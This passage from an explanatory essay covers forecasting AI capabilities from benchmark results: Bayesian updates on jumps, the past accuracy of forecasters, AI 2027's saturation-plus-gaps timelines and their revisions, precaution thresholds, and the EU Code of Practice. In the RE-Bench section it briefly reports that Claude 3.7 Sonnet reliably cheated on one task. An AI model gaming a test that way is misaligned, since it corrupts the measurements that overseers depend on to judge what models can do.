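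The probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If a stall, a jump and an ordinary rise are the only possible results on the fixed test, the probability of an ordinary rise is 0.25 if the capability is near and 0.4 if it is far. An ordinary rise would then lower the forecast to 21%, which is lower than after a stall and hard to defend. Raising the probability of a stall in the far case to 0.6 fixes this, because the forecast is then 20% after a stall and 26% after an ordinary rise.

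The possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely each result seems before the test, must average 30%, the original forecast. A forecaster who raises the estimate after every jump but ignores stalls breaks this rule, and the estimate will drift upwards even if nothing has changed.

### Three jumps with one cause

If three related benchmarks jump at once, the jumps may have one cause, such as a developer training its new model on that kind of data. Applying the ratio of 4 once for each jump would raise the forecast from 30% to more than 96%, but only by treating the jumps as independent evidence.

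Suppose that once the first benchmark has jumped, each of the others has a 0.9 probability of jumping too if the capability is near and a 0.8 probability if it is far. Each extra jump then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and all three jumps together raise the forecast to 68%, only 5 points higher than the first jump alone. Ho and colleagues found that real benchmarks also overlap heavily.

A jump on a test from another group, with different data and a different kind of grader, would raise the forecast more. If the probability of this jump, given the first, were 0.8 in the near case and 0.3 in the far case, the forecast would rise from 63% to 82%.

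### How well have people predicted scores?

Forecasters badly underestimated benchmark progress in the early 2020s but were much closer for 2025. *AI Forecasting* (2023) reviews the first round of forecasts for MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). After a year, the actual scores were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions.

A larger group did little better in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes a tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress AI later made on four tests, and the experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to one of these outcomes, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

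Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which sharply changed two of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
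| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points too low, though Epoch AI had called it fairly close before correcting the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend.

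Accuracy in forecasting scores doesn't show who is right about the longer term. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in this survey as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to views on long-term risk.

Forecasts of consequences were also less accurate than forecasts of scores. The 2025 group expected the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. But forecasters surveyed before the 2025 biology laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI help. That trial measured what people managed to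 do, whereas a company's risk rating is a judgement about what a model could enable.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra reviewed in August ten predictions from January about mathematics, games, video and event planning. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics was roughly on track, and no agent was close to planning a wedding. By contrast, an earlier Planned Obsolescence post reported that her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores.

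Cotra doesn't think the faster progress should automatically raise her odds for much larger milestones, such as the automation of AI research. One reason is that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Most narrow scientific benchmarks also consist of tasks like these.

### Should forecasters just follow the general trend?

Some forecasters largely ignore jumps on narrow benchmarks and extend a general trend. The best argument for this approach is that a trend over many tests is less sensitive to a new harness, a faulty task set or one newly learned rule. The tournament gives the approach some support, because individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Even the median of all their forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, didn't clearly beat the algorithm. However,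 many of the questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, where such algorithms do well.

A general trend also can't show that models have improved more in one field than in others. If a developer trained a model specifically to troubleshoot virology experiments, a broad index would barely move. A forecaster who had discounted the virology test would learn of the change only later, from uplift trials or real use.

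Treating each jump as an early warning avoids that delay. The case for doing so is strongest when a capability can cause serious harm before slower evidence arrives. OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on troubleshooting in April 2025, but the novice trial's results for models of that generation didn't appear until February 2026.

Someone who watches many benchmarks will see a misleading jump in at least one of them at most major releases. If each of 20 benchmarks has a 10% chance of a misleading jump at each release, and the jumps are independent, at least one will occur at about 88% of releases. If the jumps have shared causes, they will cluster, so fewer releases will have any misleading jumps, but those that do will have more of them. A jump is therefore a better reason to investigate than to announce that the capability is near.

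### Adding the gaps to a saturation date

Forecasters can also predict when models will saturate a benchmark, then add the time models will need to progress from there to doing the real job. The best-known example comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this method to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer.

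They started with RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches an expert reference solution. They left out two of its seven tasks, because a model could pass one by luck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average. A logistic curve fitted to past record scores was projected to reach that level in 2026.

They then listed what a model might still lack at that point and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates:

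| Gap after saturation | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialist skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

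The sums are only a rough guide. Each estimate has a long tail of later dates, which makes the median total larger than the sum of the medians. However, the model also assumes that AI speeds up progress along the way, which shortens the total.

The best argument for this method is that it stops forecasters from assuming that an AI that solves a benchmark can do the whole job. It also limits how far one score can move the forecast. If RE-Bench saturated six months early, the forecast date for the superhuman coder would move about six months earlier, unless the early result was also a reason to expect the gaps to close faster. For spatial biology, the gaps might include working from raw data, choosing the question, noticing a failed experiment and waiting for the next one.

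### What went wrong with the gaps

Most of the forecast depends on the gaps, and there is little evidence for them. Lifland's 80% interval for the first gap is 2 to 144 months. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at guessing which capabilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once models have closed the original ones. A reply accepts the warning but argues that it was generally clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would fall far short of the goal. In biology, people also discovered more gaps after models beat the human score on LAB-Bench's cloning questions.

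In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorses the same method and calls it clever, but its median from the model was January 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. When FutureSearch allowed for factors outside the model, it moved its median to November 2033. It also warns that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

Lifland and Jurkovic later found an error in their code. If AI sped up research 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end, they had meant the speedup to be 1.87-fold halfway through, which comes from increasing only the part above 1. The code increased the whole number and got 3.06-fold. Correcting this would have moved the model's median by about nine months. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable.

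The dates have since moved in both directions, though the milestone has changed as well:

| Date | Reason for the change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original saturation-plus-gaps model | Superhuman coder in 2028 (Lifland) or 2027 (Jurkovic) |
| May 2025 | Feedback on the model | Superhuman coder in 2030 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Evidence from the previous three months | Automated coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
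| August 2026 | New measures of coding speed and revenue | Automated coder slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all authors) |

Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the later forecasts. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher could replace a team of the world's best human researchers.

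The April 2026 change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By then the group had replaced its RE-Bench model with one that used METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) identifies "huge weaknesses" in that approach too, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

The August update therefore favors extending the trend in how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speedup at the time, a 20-fold speedup for an automated coder, and five months for the part of the speedup above 1 to double. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the speedup at the time were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study of developers, the date would be about a year later.

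AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the speedup of AI research was behind it. By August the authors put overall progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The largest recent change relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, rather than on a narrow benchmark (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions about task difficulty. It also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

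If AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But the 80% share is a guess, and even if it is right, the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives a factor from 1.08 to 2.5. The estimate is a good reason to bring the forecast forward, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind the estimate.

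Lifland's adjustments show how hard it is to correct for unknown errors. In 2025 his model predicted December 2028, and he moved his overall forecast to 2030 because the model might be wrong in ways he hadn't noticed. In August 2026 he said 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. Three months later, he and his co-authors expected AI to reach an arguably harder milestone in 2027.

### Acting before the forecast passes 50%

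A precaution can be worth taking even when the danger probably isn't near. If a precaution costs $C$, and prevents a loss of $A$ if the capability is near, it is worth taking when

$$P(\text{near})>\frac{C}{A}$$

Continuing the invented example, suppose the capability is a dangerous one and a developer is considering three precautions:

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if near | Worth taking above |
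|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun older models on the new tasks | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Start an uplift trial and prepare safeguards | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Delay the release | 12 | 20 | 60% |

The ambiguous jump raises the forecast from 30% to 42%. The capability still probably won't arrive by the date, but the trial and the safeguards are now worthwhile for the developer. A delay isn't worthwhile unless the jump holds up on fixed tasks. The rerun is worth doing even after a stall, and for a test like SpatialBench it might cost less than $100 per model.

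When the possible harm is large and irreversible, a missed warning is usually worse than a false alarm. A precaution that does a tenth as much harm as it would prevent breaks even when nine out of ten warnings are false. But false alarms also do harm. Safeguards already block some legitimate biology research, including work on defences against disease, and people may stop responding if most warnings turn out to be false.

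The balance between acting early and waiting is different when the forecast is about faster science. A laboratory that ignores a promising agent for six months loses some time but can adopt it later, while one that lays off its analysts after a misleading jump may struggle to replace them. Two people with the same forecast can therefore reasonably act at different points.

### What the EU Code requires

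The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits developers whose models pose "systemic risk" to forecasting risk, but not benchmark scores. These developers divide risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For each risk with such tiers, they must estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

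The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. The developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also use best efforts to keep collecting information for these timelines after a model's release, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains them. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework from METR, includes such estimates for risks from cyberattacks to biological weapons.

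The other requirements are looser. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. Forecasting trends in computing power or algorithms is only one of several suggested ways to gather information.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with the European Commission due to start enforcing them a year later.

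Samwald and colleagues require companies that sign to act before they are certain. Their safety margins must allow for later capability gains, tests that failed to draw out a model's best performance, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures to keep the risk acceptable before going ahead with the model. A replicated jump on a virology or DNA-design test could be part of the evidence for such a forecast, even if the model is still below the next tier.
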